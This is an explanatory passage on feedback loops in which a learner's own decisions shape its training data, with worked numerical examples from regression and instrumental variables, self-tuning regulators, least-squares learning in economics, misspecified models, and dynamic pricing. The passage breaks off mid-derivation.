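# Feedback loops in which a learner's decisions generate its own training data

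## Regression, decisions and instruments: the background

A learner is any person, firm or algorithm that estimates something from data and acts on the estimate. A feedback loop arises when the learner's actions also determine which data it sees next. Delivery platforms such as Meituan and Uber Eats create such a loop when they set bonuses for their riders. A platform wants the bonus that brings the most value over the long run. Nobody can measure long-run value directly, so the managers rely on a score that combines measures such as delivery times, short-term profit and customer ratings. They regress the score on past bonuses, set new bonuses according to the result, collect new scores for a while, and run the regression again.

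Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity*, use this example and point out that riders with a large bonus at stake may press customers for good ratings, which raises the score but not satisfaction. Here the true reward is long-run value, the observed reward is the score, and the policy is the platform's rule for choosing a bonus in each situation. The gap between the two rewards widens as the bonus rises, so a manager who trusts the scores will overestimate how well bonuses work and raise them. The platform then collects its next scores under the higher bonuses. The cycle stops only when new data produce the same estimate that the manager used to set the bonuses, and by then the error may be much larger than it was at first.

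Most of the theory of regression deals with a single round of this cycle, in which all the data come from one fixed policy.

### Why more data may not help

Let x be the bonus, y the observed score, and θ the effect of one extra euro of bonus, which is what the platform wants to know. Everything else that moves the score goes into an error term ε, so that y = θx + ε. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the usual way of fitting a line, gives a slope that approaches the following value as the data accumulate:

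θ + Cov(x, ε) / Var(x)

The second term, the static bias, is the covariance of the variable and the error divided by the variance of the variable. If the error is uncorrelated with the bonus, the covariance is zero and the noise in the score averages out with more data. If they are correlated, which economists call endogeneity, more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

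A small example shows the size of the effect. Each euro of bonus causes a 2-point rise in the score. Whatever the riders do, generous customer ratings add 1 point in holiday weeks, and harsh ratings subtract 1 point in ordinary weeks. The manager pays 2 euros more in holiday weeks because there are more orders to deliver. Head office also draws lots among the districts every week, and the winners pay their riders another 2 euros. Holidays and lots are independent, and the four possible combinations are equally common.

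| Week | Lot | Bonus (x) | Error (ε) | Observed score (y = 2x + ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Lost | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | Won | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Holiday | Lost | 3 | +1 | 7 |
| Holiday | Won | 5 | +1 | 11 |

The bonus has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, and its covariance with the error is 1. The static bias is therefore 1/2, so OLS gives 2.5 points per euro instead of 2.

This error carries over directly to the policy. If a bonus of a euros costs a²/2, in the same units as the score, the best bonus equals the effect θ. The platform should pay 2 euros but will pay 2.50.

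The static bias also depends on the policy that produced the data. If head office stops drawing lots, the bonus varies only with the holidays. Its variance falls to 1 while the covariance stays at 1, so the bias doubles and OLS gives 3, even though customers rate exactly as before.

### Where the correlation comes from

*Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (Henningsen, Low and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to consider each possible source of endogeneity separately. In the table, the source is an omitted variable, the holiday. A manager who recorded holidays and included them in the regression would get the right answer. Often, though, nobody has recorded the omitted variable, such as what a customer already meant to do. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports large field experiments on eBay's search advertising,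 which found returns that were a fraction of conventional non-experimental estimates. People who click on search ads were often going to buy anyway. Ads on searches for the brand's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. The other ads did not influence purchases by frequent users, who accounted for most of the advertising spending.

Measurement error can push in the opposite direction. If clerks record the bonus with random mistakes, the recorded figure varies more than the true one and the estimated slope shrinks towards zero. With a true variance of 2 and mistakes with a variance of 0.5, a true effect of 2 is estimated as 1.6. Random mistakes in the score only add noise, but mistakes that vary with the bonus, as in coaxed ratings, bias the slope. Henningsen and colleagues also list reverse causality, which would arise if managers raised bonuses because scores had dropped.

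Selection concerns who ends up in the data. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, explains it with a 1951 model of occupational choice, in which each person either hunts or fishes, whichever brings in more. Suppose Ann could catch 10 by fishing or 6 by hunting, while Ben could catch 4 by fishing or 9 by hunting. Ann fishes and Ben hunts, so in the records fishing comes out ahead by 1, but averaged over both people, fishing brings in 0.5 less than hunting. Imbens sees this as the old difference between statisticians, who started from experiments in which chance assigned the treatment, and economists, who started from people who chose it.

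Misspecification means using a model that cannot represent the true relationship, for example a straight line where the truth is a curve. Suppose the score follows 6x − x²/2, where x is the bonus in euros. A platform that has tried bonuses of 1 and 3 euros will find a slope of 4, and one that has tried 3 and 5 euros will find a slope of 2. Their slopes differ, even though both measured accurately, because each fitted a line to the part of the curve that its own policy covered.

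### Instruments and two-stage least squares

Economists began to develop a remedy in the 1920s for cases in which they could neither run an experiment nor observe every confounding variable. The remedy uses an instrument, which is a variable that shifts the bonus but is unrelated to the error in the score, such as the lot in the example.

The first stage of two-stage least squares (2SLS) predicts the bonus from the lot alone. Districts that lost paid 1 or 3 euros, on average 2, and districts that won paid 3 or 5, on average 4. The second stage regresses the score on these predicted bonuses. Losing districts scored 1 or 7, on average 4, and winning districts scored 5 or 11, on average 8. The estimate is therefore 4 extra points for 2 extra euros, or 2 points per euro, which is the true effect. The holidays don't bias it because they are equally common among winners and losers.

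The method needs two conditions, relevance and exclusion. Relevance requires that the instrument move the bonus. Exclusion requires that it affect the score only through the bonus and have no other connection with the error. Researchers can test relevance in the data, usually with the first-stage F-statistic, which measures how well the instrument predicts the explanatory variable. They long accepted a value of 10, but Henningsen and colleagues cite newer work in which OLS often comes closer to the truth than 2SLS when the value is below 20. Henningsen and colleagues recommend at least 50 when there is only one instrument.

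Exclusion is harder to check. When the explanatory variable is continuous, exclusion can't be tested without further assumptions. Some tests exist for discrete variables, and they can reveal a bad instrument, but passing them doesn't prove that an instrument is good. Researchers therefore have to argue for exclusion from what they know about how the data came about.

A bad instrument can be worse than none. If winning the draw also lifts morale, and morale adds 3 points to the score, 2SLS gives 3.5 and OLS gives 3.25. Henningsen and colleagues report a comparison with an experimental benchmark in which a doubtful instrument led to an overestimate of up to 82%, against 35% for OLS. Even good instruments give less precise estimates, because 2SLS discards most of the variation in the data. Across 70 published designs, the standard errors of 2SLS were on average six times those of OLS. Where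 the effect differs from case to case, 2SLS generally recovers at best the average effect for those whose bonus the instrument changed, which may not be the average the platform needs.

An instrument that works only by moving the bonus also cannot, in general, separate the good a bonus does from the misreporting it causes. In the table, the error accompanied the bonus because both followed the holidays. Suppose instead that each euro of bonus leads riders to coax another half point out of customers. The score is then 2.5x, and the lot moves the coaxing along with the bonus. OLS and 2SLS both give 2.5. To separate the two effects, the platform needs a better measure of the true reward or some other knowledge of how the misreporting works.

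### Repeated decisions

Regression theory usually covers only estimation. Reinforcement learning also studies how to learn good decisions from their results. Its simplest setting with changing circumstances is the contextual bandit. In each round, the learner observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. Each situation is drawn from the same distribution, independently of everything that came before, so statisticians call this the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) case. Typical examples in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) are choosing an advertisement for the web page a user has open and choosing a treatment for the next patient in a clinical trial.

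A bandit learner observes only the reward of the action it takes. If an action's early rewards happen to be low, the learner may underestimate that action, never try it again, and so never correct the estimate. The usual solution is exploration, which means deliberately trying actions that do not currently look best.

Li and colleagues distinguish exploration from the use of instruments because, if the observed rewards are biased, trying more actions only produces more biased rewards. That is right for coaxed ratings, but when the learner explores at random, as with the draw in the example, the exploration is also an instrument. A platform that set every bonus at random could use OLS safely, since the bonus would no longer vary with the holidays. A platform that randomises only part of the bonus needs 2SLS to keep the random part and discard the rest.

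In a Markov decision process (MDP), the current action also affects the next situation. For example, a generous bonus may improve the service this month and bring more users next month. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by the condition that the reward and the next situation depend only on the current situation and action, not on earlier history. The contextual bandit is the special case with a horizon of one step.

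To weigh rewards that arrive at different times, the learner multiplies a reward t periods ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Gazi and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the process continues for another period, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or 20 periods when γ = 0.95.

The Q-function of a policy, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of all rewards when the learner takes action a in situation s and follows the policy from then on. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

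Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here r(s, a) is the true immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. A learner that knows Q\* can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each situation.

Because periods are linked in an MDP, scoring errors that are harmless in a contextual bandit can change how actions rank. Suppose customers rate 1 point too high in months with many users, whatever the bonus. If a contextual bandit learner judges each kind of month separately, the ranking stays the same because every bonus gets the same extra point. In an MDP, however, a high bonus might raise the chance of a busy next month from 30% to 50%. That increase adds a spurious 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 points to the bonus's Q-value from next month's ratings alone. The policy also affects how often each situation appears in the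 next data set.

### Wrong scores, selected samples and a world that responds

Writers on feedback loops often conflate problems that need different solutions. With the coaxed ratings, the problem is inaccurate reward observations. The platform already has a score for every bonus it pays, so collecting more of the same scores will not help.

A lender with accurate records can still misjudge applicants, because it learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give similar examples of employers, who learn about the skills of those they hired, and police forces, which register crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol. Exploration does help here, since lending to an applicant who looks doubtful produces an accurate record of whether that applicant repays. Reweighting also helps,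 provided the lender knows how likely it was to accept each applicant and gave everyone some chance. If it accepted one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each accepted applicant of that kind counts ten times.

In other cases, the world itself responds to the policy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, mention traffic forecasts. A service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. The forecast fails because drivers act on it, even though the sensor readings and the map were accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a process that alternates between two steps, in which the learner optimises its model and the data then shift because the model is in use. An MDP covers one version of this, in which the world's response appears in the next situation and the learner can plan for it. If a learner treats the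 world as fixed, its estimates go out of date as soon as it acts on them.

One decision can cause all of these at once. A higher bonus may lead riders to coax ratings, drive away annoyed customers who would have given low ratings, and attract riders who drive differently. Pagan and colleagues make the same point about lending, where a decision may change a person's credit score, their ability to repay and the pool of future applicants.

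Their simulations of a recommendation platform also show that a loop can make matters worse or better. In one simulation, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size. A group that began with 504 of 1,000 users had 89 after 10,000 steps. In another, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That error shrank to about zero over 50,000 steps, because the new clicks were accurate records of what people liked.

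## Least squares inside a feedback loop: control engineering and economics from the 1970s

Control engineers met the feedback loop in the early 1970s, when they built regulators that estimate how a process behaves while running it. Take a heater that has to hold a tank at a set temperature. Let y(t) be the deviation from that temperature at time t, u(t) the change in heating power, and e(t) a random disturbance with mean zero. The next deviation is

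y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t+1)

Here a is the share of a deviation that persists into the next period, and b is the effect of the power. The engineers know neither number. Their regulator follows the rule u(t) = −k y(t), which turns the power down when the tank is too hot. The gain k sets how strongly the regulator reacts.

### What a regulator can learn from its own data

Suppose a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and k = 1. Putting the rule into the equation gives

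y(t+1) = (a − bk) y(t) + e(t+1) = 0.3 y(t) + e(t+1)

The explanatory variables y and u are collinear because one is always an exact multiple of the other. A regression can therefore estimate a − bk but not a and b separately. The true pair (0.8, 0.5) fits the data no better than (1.3, 1) or (0.3, 0), and the last pair would mean that the heater has no effect. Collecting more data under the same rule only makes the estimate of a − bk, which is 0.3 here, more precise.

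*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) shows that whether this matters depends on the objective. If the regulator only has to keep the variance of y as small as possible, the best gain k is a/b, which makes a − bk zero. Every pair of estimates that fits the data at that gain has the same ratio a/b, so it leads to the same optimal gain even if both estimates are wrong.

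That changes if the regulator also has to limit its use of power. Suppose it minimises the square of the expected next deviation plus the square of the power it uses. The best gain is then ab/(b² + 1), which is 1/2 if the true values of a and b are both 1. A regulator with the false estimates a = 5/3 and b = 2 will choose a gain of 2/3 and predict that a third of each deviation will persist. In the real process, the fraction that persists is also 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Because the data fit the false estimates perfectly, the regulator keeps using this gain, which makes the sum it is trying to minimise 11% larger than necessary for each deviation.

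Vignola and colleagues measure such losses by regret, the total extra cost compared with the best controller. When the errors that feedback hides are harmless, a short phase of exploration is enough to keep expected regret over T periods from growing faster than log² T. They also prove that no method can guarantee regret below the order of √T near a system where some hidden error matters.

Disturbances often last for several periods, as when a draught cools the tank, and least squares then gives a biased estimate even if the regulator is switched off and there is no feedback. The error term becomes e(t+1) + c e(t). Since e(t) has already affected y(t), the regressor y(t) is correlated with the error term. This is the same endogeneity as in the bonus example, with the draught in place of the holiday.

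### A test signal as an instrument

Engineers can solve both problems by adding a test signal r(t) to the power, so that u(t) = −k y(t) + r(t). The signal is random, like the lots head office drew among the districts. Torsten Söderström and Petre Stoica, who did much to establish instrumental variables in control engineering, use outside signals like this as instruments.

The calculation takes two steps. Because r(t) is unrelated to y(t) and to every disturbance, its covariance with the next deviation comes entirely from the heater:

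Cov(y(t+1), r(t)) = b Var(r)

One period later, the share a − bk of that effect is left:

Cov(y(t+2), r(t)) = (a − bk) b Var(r)

With the numbers above, one unit of test power raises the next deviation by 0.5 and the one after it by 0.15. The first effect gives the engineers b = 0.5. The second effect is 0.3 times the first, and since they know that k = 1, they can calculate a = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, even when draughts are lasting.

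Without feedback, the engineers would not need a separate signal, because they could construct the instrument from the input itself, as Dahleh does in *System Identification*, a set of MIT lecture notes. Under feedback, the input reacts to earlier disturbances, so only the part that comes from outside the loop is safe to use as an instrument. Even with a valid instrument, precision is limited by what is known about the noise. Gilson and Van den Hof (2005), in *Instrumental variable methods for closed-loop system identification*, note that the most precise instrumental estimator requires exact knowledge of how the noise behaves. For processes modelled in continuous time, *Consistency analysis of refined instrumental variable methods for continuous-time system identification* (2024) still lists several open questions about how a widely used instrumental method performs under feedback.

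A test signal also disturbs the process that the regulator is supposed to keep steady. Taylor (1976), in *Methods of Efficient Parameter Estimation in Control Problems*, found that several well-known control rules produce estimates whose variances are unacceptably large and shrink extremely slowly as data accumulate. His alternative rules gave better estimates with a fairly small loss in control performance, but the loss grew with the number of parameters estimated.

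### Biased estimates and an optimal regulator

Åström and Wittenmark (1973) proved in *On Self-Tuning Regulators* that if the estimates of a certain simple regulator converge, the regulator ends up with the control rule that engineers would have computed had they known the process exactly. They called this somewhat surprising because the least-squares estimates are biased.

*Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström, 1975) explains the result with a process like the tank, with lasting disturbances e(t+1) + c e(t). The regulator's model fixes b at 1 and omits c. At each step the regulator estimates a by least squares and uses the estimate as its gain. If the model were right, this gain would bring the expected next deviation to zero.

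Suppose the regulator has run for a long time with gain k. Least squares then returns

new estimate of a = k + ρ(k)

where ρ(k) is the correlation between one deviation and the next under that gain. The estimate stops changing only when this correlation is zero. But zero correlation is also what the best regulator achieves here, because as long as today's deviation helps to predict tomorrow's, a different gain would make tomorrow's smaller.

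Let a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0.3, and let the disturbances have a variance of 1. The correlation disappears at a gain of a + c = 0.8, so the regulator settles on 0.8 as its estimate of a, which is 0.3 too high. This bias compensates exactly for the term that the model omits, so each deviation consists only of the newest disturbance and has a variance of 1, the lowest possible. If the regulator used the true value of 0.5 as its gain, the variance would rise to 1.09.

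This works because the regulator minimises variance, but only if the estimates converge. Åström mentions that Lennart Ljung had constructed examples in which they don't. The method still worked well enough for industrial use. Åström lists applications to a paper machine, an ore crusher and a supertanker, whose self-tuning autopilot had been running for more than a year. The simplest version took no more than 30 lines of Fortran.

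### Accurate measurements and a wrong control

Economists were studying a similar problem at the time. A policymaker chooses x to bring an outcome y to a target, where y = α + βx + ε, α and β are unknown, and the errors ε are independent with mean zero. The obvious approach is certainty equivalence, which means acting on the current estimates as if they were correct. The policymaker fits a line to all the data so far, chooses the x at which the line meets the target, observes the outcome and fits the line again.

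Taylor and Anderson (1976) simulated the rule in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, and their results suggested that it converges to the right control with probability one. Anderson lectured on the problem in London, and the statistician Herbert Robbins was in the audience. Robbins and Lai took up the conjecture and proved it false in 1982, as Lai and Yuan (2021) recount in *Stochastic Approximation*.

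An example shows how the rule can fail. Suppose y = x + ε, the target is 5, and the policymaker may choose any x from 3 to 6. The right choice is 5. The policymaker first tries x = 4 and, by bad luck, observes 7 instead of 4. The next trial, at x = 6, gives 6. The line through these two points slopes downwards and would reach the target at x = 8. Since 8 is not allowed, the policymaker chooses 6 again. Further trials at 6 also give about 6, so the line hardly moves. With positive probability, the policymaker never goes back to x = 4, where a single repetition would probably have exposed the error, and the outcome stays one unit too high for ever.

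The measurements in this example are accurate. The errors average out at every x, and a policymaker who chose x at random would soon find the true line. This policymaker still has the wrong control, whereas the regulator in the tank had the right control despite a wrong estimate.

Robbins and Lai had two conflicting aims, because good control keeps x close to its best value, while estimating the slope requires x to vary. Lai and Yuan give a sufficient condition for learning the true values, which Lai proved with Ching-Zong Wei in 1982. For the straight line, the least squares estimates converge to the true values if the sum of squared differences between the x's and their mean grows faster than the logarithm of the number of trials. Someone who already knew the slope and had to learn only the intercept would control so well that this sum grew no faster than the logarithm, so optimal control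 falls just short of the condition.

Later work suggests that the problem does not depend on the limits on x. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) shows that estimates can also converge to an uninformative fixed point, a value that leads to a control from which the learner learns nothing more about the unknown parameter. The usual remedy is exploration, which engineers call dithering when it consists of small random changes to the control. Keskin and Zeevi instead propose discarding old observations at well-chosen times. In the example, a policymaker who dropped the unlucky 7 would lose the only evidence for a downward slope.

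### The T-map and its two stability conditions

In the 1980s economists turned to learners whose beliefs change what they are trying to predict. Traders who expect a high price next month buy now and push the price up, while farmers who expect a high price at harvest plant more and push it down. *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models* (Marcet and Sargent, 1989) describes all such cases with one function, the T-map, which takes the parameter x that people currently act on and returns the estimate T(x) that the resulting data would produce. At a fixed point, where T(x) = x, people who act on x generate data that confirm x.

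Two simple maps serve as examples, with prices measured as deviations from their usual level. The traders' map is T(x) = 1 + 0.5x, with a fixed point at 2, and the farmers' map is T(x) = 1 − 2x, with a fixed point at 1/3. Everyone starts with a forecast of 0, and there is no random noise.

A learner that re-estimates from only the new data each round moves from x to T(x), while one that weights all the data so far equally moves to the average of all the results so far.

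| Round | Traders, new data only | Traders, average of all data | Farmers, new data only | Farmers, average of all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.375 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.453 | −5 | 1/3 |

The traders approach 2 whether they use only the latest result or an average. The farmers reach 1/3 if they average, but overshoot by more and more if they use only the latest harvest.

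The slope of the map, s, explains the difference. Let d be the distance from the fixed point. With full re-estimation, each round multiplies d by s:

dₙ = s dₙ₋₁, and therefore dₙ = sⁿ d₀

This shrinks to zero only if s lies between −1 and 1. A learner who averages moves only 1/n of the way towards T(x) in round n, so that

xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + (1/n) [T(xₙ₋₁) − xₙ₋₁], and therefore dₙ = [1 − (1 − s)/n] dₙ₋₁

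If s is below 1, the factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1 from some round onwards. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, the product of these factors goes to zero, however negative s is. If s is above 1, every factor exceeds 1 and the error grows without bound. Averaging therefore eliminates the error in a loop that overshoots, but not in one where an error produces a larger error in the same direction.

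It can also be very slow. With averaging, the distance shrinks roughly like n to the power −(1 − s). The traders, with a slope of 0.5, reach only about 1.89 after 100 rounds, whereas full re-estimation passes that point in the fifth round. With a slope of 0.9, the learner would need ten billion times as much data to cut the distance to a tenth of its size.

Marcet and Sargent prove the general version, with noise and many parameters, by a method that Ljung had developed for control engineering. Since the steps become ever smaller, the noise averages out and the estimates β follow a differential equation:

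dβ/dt = T(β) − β

QuantEcon's online lecture *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* adds that time in this equation corresponds roughly to the logarithm of the number of observations, which is why learning slows down so much. Unless the estimates are artificially limited, least squares can settle only at a fixed point. If the slope there is above 1, the probability of converging to it is zero. With several parameters, the eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes replace the slope s, and their real parts must be below 1.

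The slope condition guarantees convergence only if the estimates remain in a region from which the differential equation leads to the fixed point. Marcet and Sargent therefore let the learner ignore observations that would push the estimates outside a chosen region. If the region is badly chosen, the estimates can get stuck near its edge. The learner in their model also wrongly treats the world as constant throughout, while its own learning is changing it.

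The self-tuning regulator fits the same scheme, with the map T(k) = k + ρ(k). Near the best gain, the map's slope is 1 − b, where b is the true effect of the power, which the engineers assume is 1. If b is 3, the slope is −2, as for the farmers. A regulator that kept only its latest data would then move away from the best gain, but one that kept all its data and averaged all of it could still find it. If b is negative, so that the engineers have its sign wrong, the slope is above 1 and averaging fails too. For the delivery platform, the slope is how much the next estimate changes when the bonus rises by one euro. A curved map, which bandit learners can have, may have several fixed points.

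### Learners with a wrong model

Marcet and Sargent assume that the learner's regression includes every variable that matters. Economists had long wondered what happens when it doesn't. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) traces the question to the early 1970s, when Frank Hahn described equilibrium as a state in which new data no longer lead people to revise their theories. In 1975, Alan Kirman modeled firms that hold mistaken theories of their market. These economists did not connect their work to a theorem that the statistician Robert Berk had published in 1966.

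Berk studied a Bayesian learner whose list of possible explanations does not include the truth. The learner ends up with the explanation that has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what happens and its probability under the explanation. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only 25%, 30%, 60% and 90% as chances of heads. The learner will become certain of 60%. If the only candidates are 25% and 75%, they fit equally badly, and the learner swings forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

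The learner's beliefs do not affect how the coin lands. In *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016), Esponda and Pouzo extended the idea to learners whose actions affect the data. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each person acts optimally given a belief, and that belief is the one, among those the person considers possible, that best fits the data these actions produce. When the errors are normal with a known variance, the best fit is the least-squares fit, so for a single learner with such a model the equilibrium is a fixed point of the T-map.

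Suppose again that the delivery platform's score follows 6x − x²/2 and that a bonus of x costs x²/2. The best bonus is 3 euros, which brings 13.5 points at a cost of 4.5. But the managers believe that the score is proportional to the bonus. If they pay x, they find an average of 6 − x/2 points per euro, and they set the next bonus equal to that number. The fixed point is 4 euros. There the managers get the 16 points they expect, but only 8 remain after costs, instead of 9 with the best bonus.

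Exploration would free the policymaker stuck at x = 6, but it would do little for these managers. If they varied the bonus slightly around 4 euros, each extra euro would add about 2 points, not 4. This is evidence against proportionality, but the managers consider only proportional rules, and the best-fitting one still gives about 4 points per euro. The policymaker's situation is closer to what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which people's beliefs agree with everything they observe and are wrong only about what they never try.

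Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge that people in this framework never suspect their model is wrong. This assumption is natural for a bias that nobody notices, but less so for analysts who know they are simplifying. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (2021) extended the concept to decisions that affect the next situation.

### When learning makes decisions worse

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, apply this framework to people who overestimate their own ability. A manager works with a team of unknown quality φ and chooses how much work e to delegate. Average output is

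a + φ − L(e − φ)

where a is the manager's ability and L is the loss from delegating too much or too little. The best choice is to delegate exactly as much as the team's quality warrants, e = φ. The manager is certain of an ability higher than the true one and never revises that view, so any disappointing result must be the team's fault.

Suppose the manager's ability is 10, the manager believes it is 13, and the team's quality is 20. Each unit of delegation above or below the team's quality reduces output by half a unit. The manager starts with the correct view of the team, delegates 20 and expects an output of 33. The actual output is 30. The manager can explain the shortfall by concluding that the team's quality is 18, since 13 + 18, minus a loss of 1 for delegating 2 units too much, is 30. If the manager could not change the delegation, the error would stop there.

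But the manager now delegates only 18. This wastes some of the team's ability, output falls to 29, and the manager blames the team again. The manager's estimate of the team's quality drops to 16.7, then to 15.8, and ends at 14. There the manager expects 13 + 14 = 27 and gets 10 + 20 − 3 = 27. The error about the team has grown from 2 to 6 because the manager could adjust how much to delegate after each new estimate.

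Heidhues and colleagues show that the damage is greater where good decisions matter more. If each unit of wrong delegation reduces output by 0.8 instead of 0.5, the manager's estimate of the team falls to 5 and output falls to 18. The lost output is then four times the manager's overconfidence, and in principle the multiple has no limit. Underconfidence is much less harmful. A manager who believes their ability is 7 at first sees better output than expected and delegates too much. The resulting loss corrects part of the manager's optimism about the team. If each unit of wrong delegation reduces output by 0.5, the estimate of the team settles at 22 and the lost output is 1.

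The conclusion depends on how ability and team quality affect output and the best action. If only their total matters for both, the manager underestimates the team by just enough to get the total right, and so acts optimally. Similarly, the minimum-variance regulator could work with wrong estimates of a and b as long as their ratio was right. Learning is self-defeating when the best action depends on the team's quality but hardly at all on the manager's ability, or when it depends on the two in opposite directions, as with delegation.

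Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the beliefs converge with probability one. The manager then predicts average output correctly, so comparing the prediction errors with the true noise would reveal nothing wrong, even with unlimited data. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* found the same pattern of increasingly mistaken beliefs in the laboratory. Letting biased participants experiment and gather new information did not help them, and in some cases left them worse off.

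## Sellers who learn demand from their own prices, 1974 to 2026

A shop that estimates demand from its own sales is in much the same position as the policymaker who kept choosing x = 6, because it doesn't see what it would have sold at another price. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild concluded that a seller with a limited set of prices is not certain to learn the true demand, even if it plans as well as possible, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. Testing a price that looks bad costs money now, and the seller values later gains less than present ones, so at some point it can make sense to stop testing. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that the same can happen when the seller may choose any price in a range.

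Economists call this outcome incomplete learning. Rothschild's seller weighs the value of a test before deciding against it, but in practice companies commonly estimate demand, charge whatever price looks best, and repeat. Harrison and colleagues studied the results of this practice.

### The uninformative price

In their main example, each customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, where p is the price, and the seller doesn't know which formula is true. The best price is 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, both formulas give a probability of 50%, so whether a customer buys at that price doesn't help the seller tell which formula is true.

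Let q be the probability that the seller gives to the second formula. The price with the highest expected revenue is then

p = (1.4 − 0.6q) / (1.8 − 1.2q)

This equals 1 when q is 2/3, so a seller who reaches that belief charges 1, learns nothing from the next customer, and charges 1 again. Revenue stays at 0.50 per customer, although the best price would bring 0.54 if the first formula is true and 0.53 if the second is.

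A seller is quite likely to end up there. As q approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1 and each sale changes the belief less, and Harrison and colleagues prove that with straight-line demand the belief can never jump over 2/3. If the seller starts at q = 1/2, the belief must therefore end at either 0 or 2/3. For a Bayesian, today's belief equals the average of the beliefs it may lead to, so

1/2 = 2/3 × (probability of getting stuck)

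and the probability is 3/4. The seller always gets stuck if the second formula is true, and half the time if the first one is.

Other demand curves can avoid the trap. In a second example, with S-shaped (logit) curves, the price that looks best jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 when q passes 54%. The uninformative price, 0.95, lies between these two prices, so the seller never charges it and quickly learns the true curve without trying to.

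Where the trap exists, a little exploration is enough to escape it. Harrison and colleagues let the seller charge a test price whenever q came within 0.3 of 2/3. With a test price of 0.50, the seller's ignorance across 2,000 customers cost about as much as four customers bring in on average. With a test price of 1, the loss was equivalent to 144 customers, because the seller learns nothing from testing at that price.

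### The spiral-down effect

Harrison's seller chooses from a list of formulas that includes the true one. *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* (Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2019) describes a 2006 study by William Cooper, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Anton Kleywegt of an airline whose options don't include the true formula. The airline uses past bookings to decide how many seats to keep for passengers who pay the full fare, and it assumes that its decisions don't affect how many such passengers there are.

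Suppose a plane has 100 seats and each flight attracts 90 customers. All of them would pay the full fare of 300 euros if necessary, but they buy discount tickets for 100 euros while any are left. The airline believes that full-fare and discount customers are separate groups. It expects to sell 60 full-fare tickets on the first flight, so it reserves 60 seats for full-fare customers. On each later flight, it reserves as many seats as it sold at full fare on the previous one.

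| Flight | Seats kept for full fares | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 17,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 13,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 11,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 9,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 9,000 |

On the first flight, the first 40 customers take the discount tickets and the other 50 pay in full. Ten of the seats the airline held for full-fare customers stay empty, so it lowers its forecast of full-fare sales to 50 and offers ten more discount tickets on the next flight. Ten more customers who would have paid 300 euros now pay 100, full-fare sales drop to 40, and the airline lowers its forecast again. By the sixth flight, nobody pays the full fare. The airline would have earned 27,000 euros per flight by offering no discounts.

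The T-map here is T(y) = y − 10 when y, the number of seats kept, is at least 10. It has slope 1 and no fixed point above zero, so the forecast keeps falling toward zero. Averaging all past flights only delays the decline. The airline would still keep more than 10 seats after 80 flights, but fewer than 10 after 83. Cooper and colleagues found that revenue falls to the worst possible level under a broad class of statistical methods.

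The booking records are all accurate, but the airline never checks how full-fare sales respond to the number of seats it keeps for them. If it kept 60 seats on some flights and 61 on others, it would find that the extra seat turns one discount sale into a full-fare sale and earns 200 euros more.

### When a wrong demand curve leads to the right price

A seller who makes this kind of comparison can do well even with a wrong model, as Besbes and Zeevi (2012) show in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*. Their seller assumes that demand is a straight line, although it actually follows some curve λ(p). In each stage, the seller charges its current best price for a while and then a slightly different price for equally long. It fits a line to the results, computes the price that would maximise revenue if the line were right, and starts the next stage at that price.

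If the two prices are close together and there is no noise, the line has the same height and slope as the true curve at the current price. The next price is then

p/2 − λ(p) / (2λ′(p))

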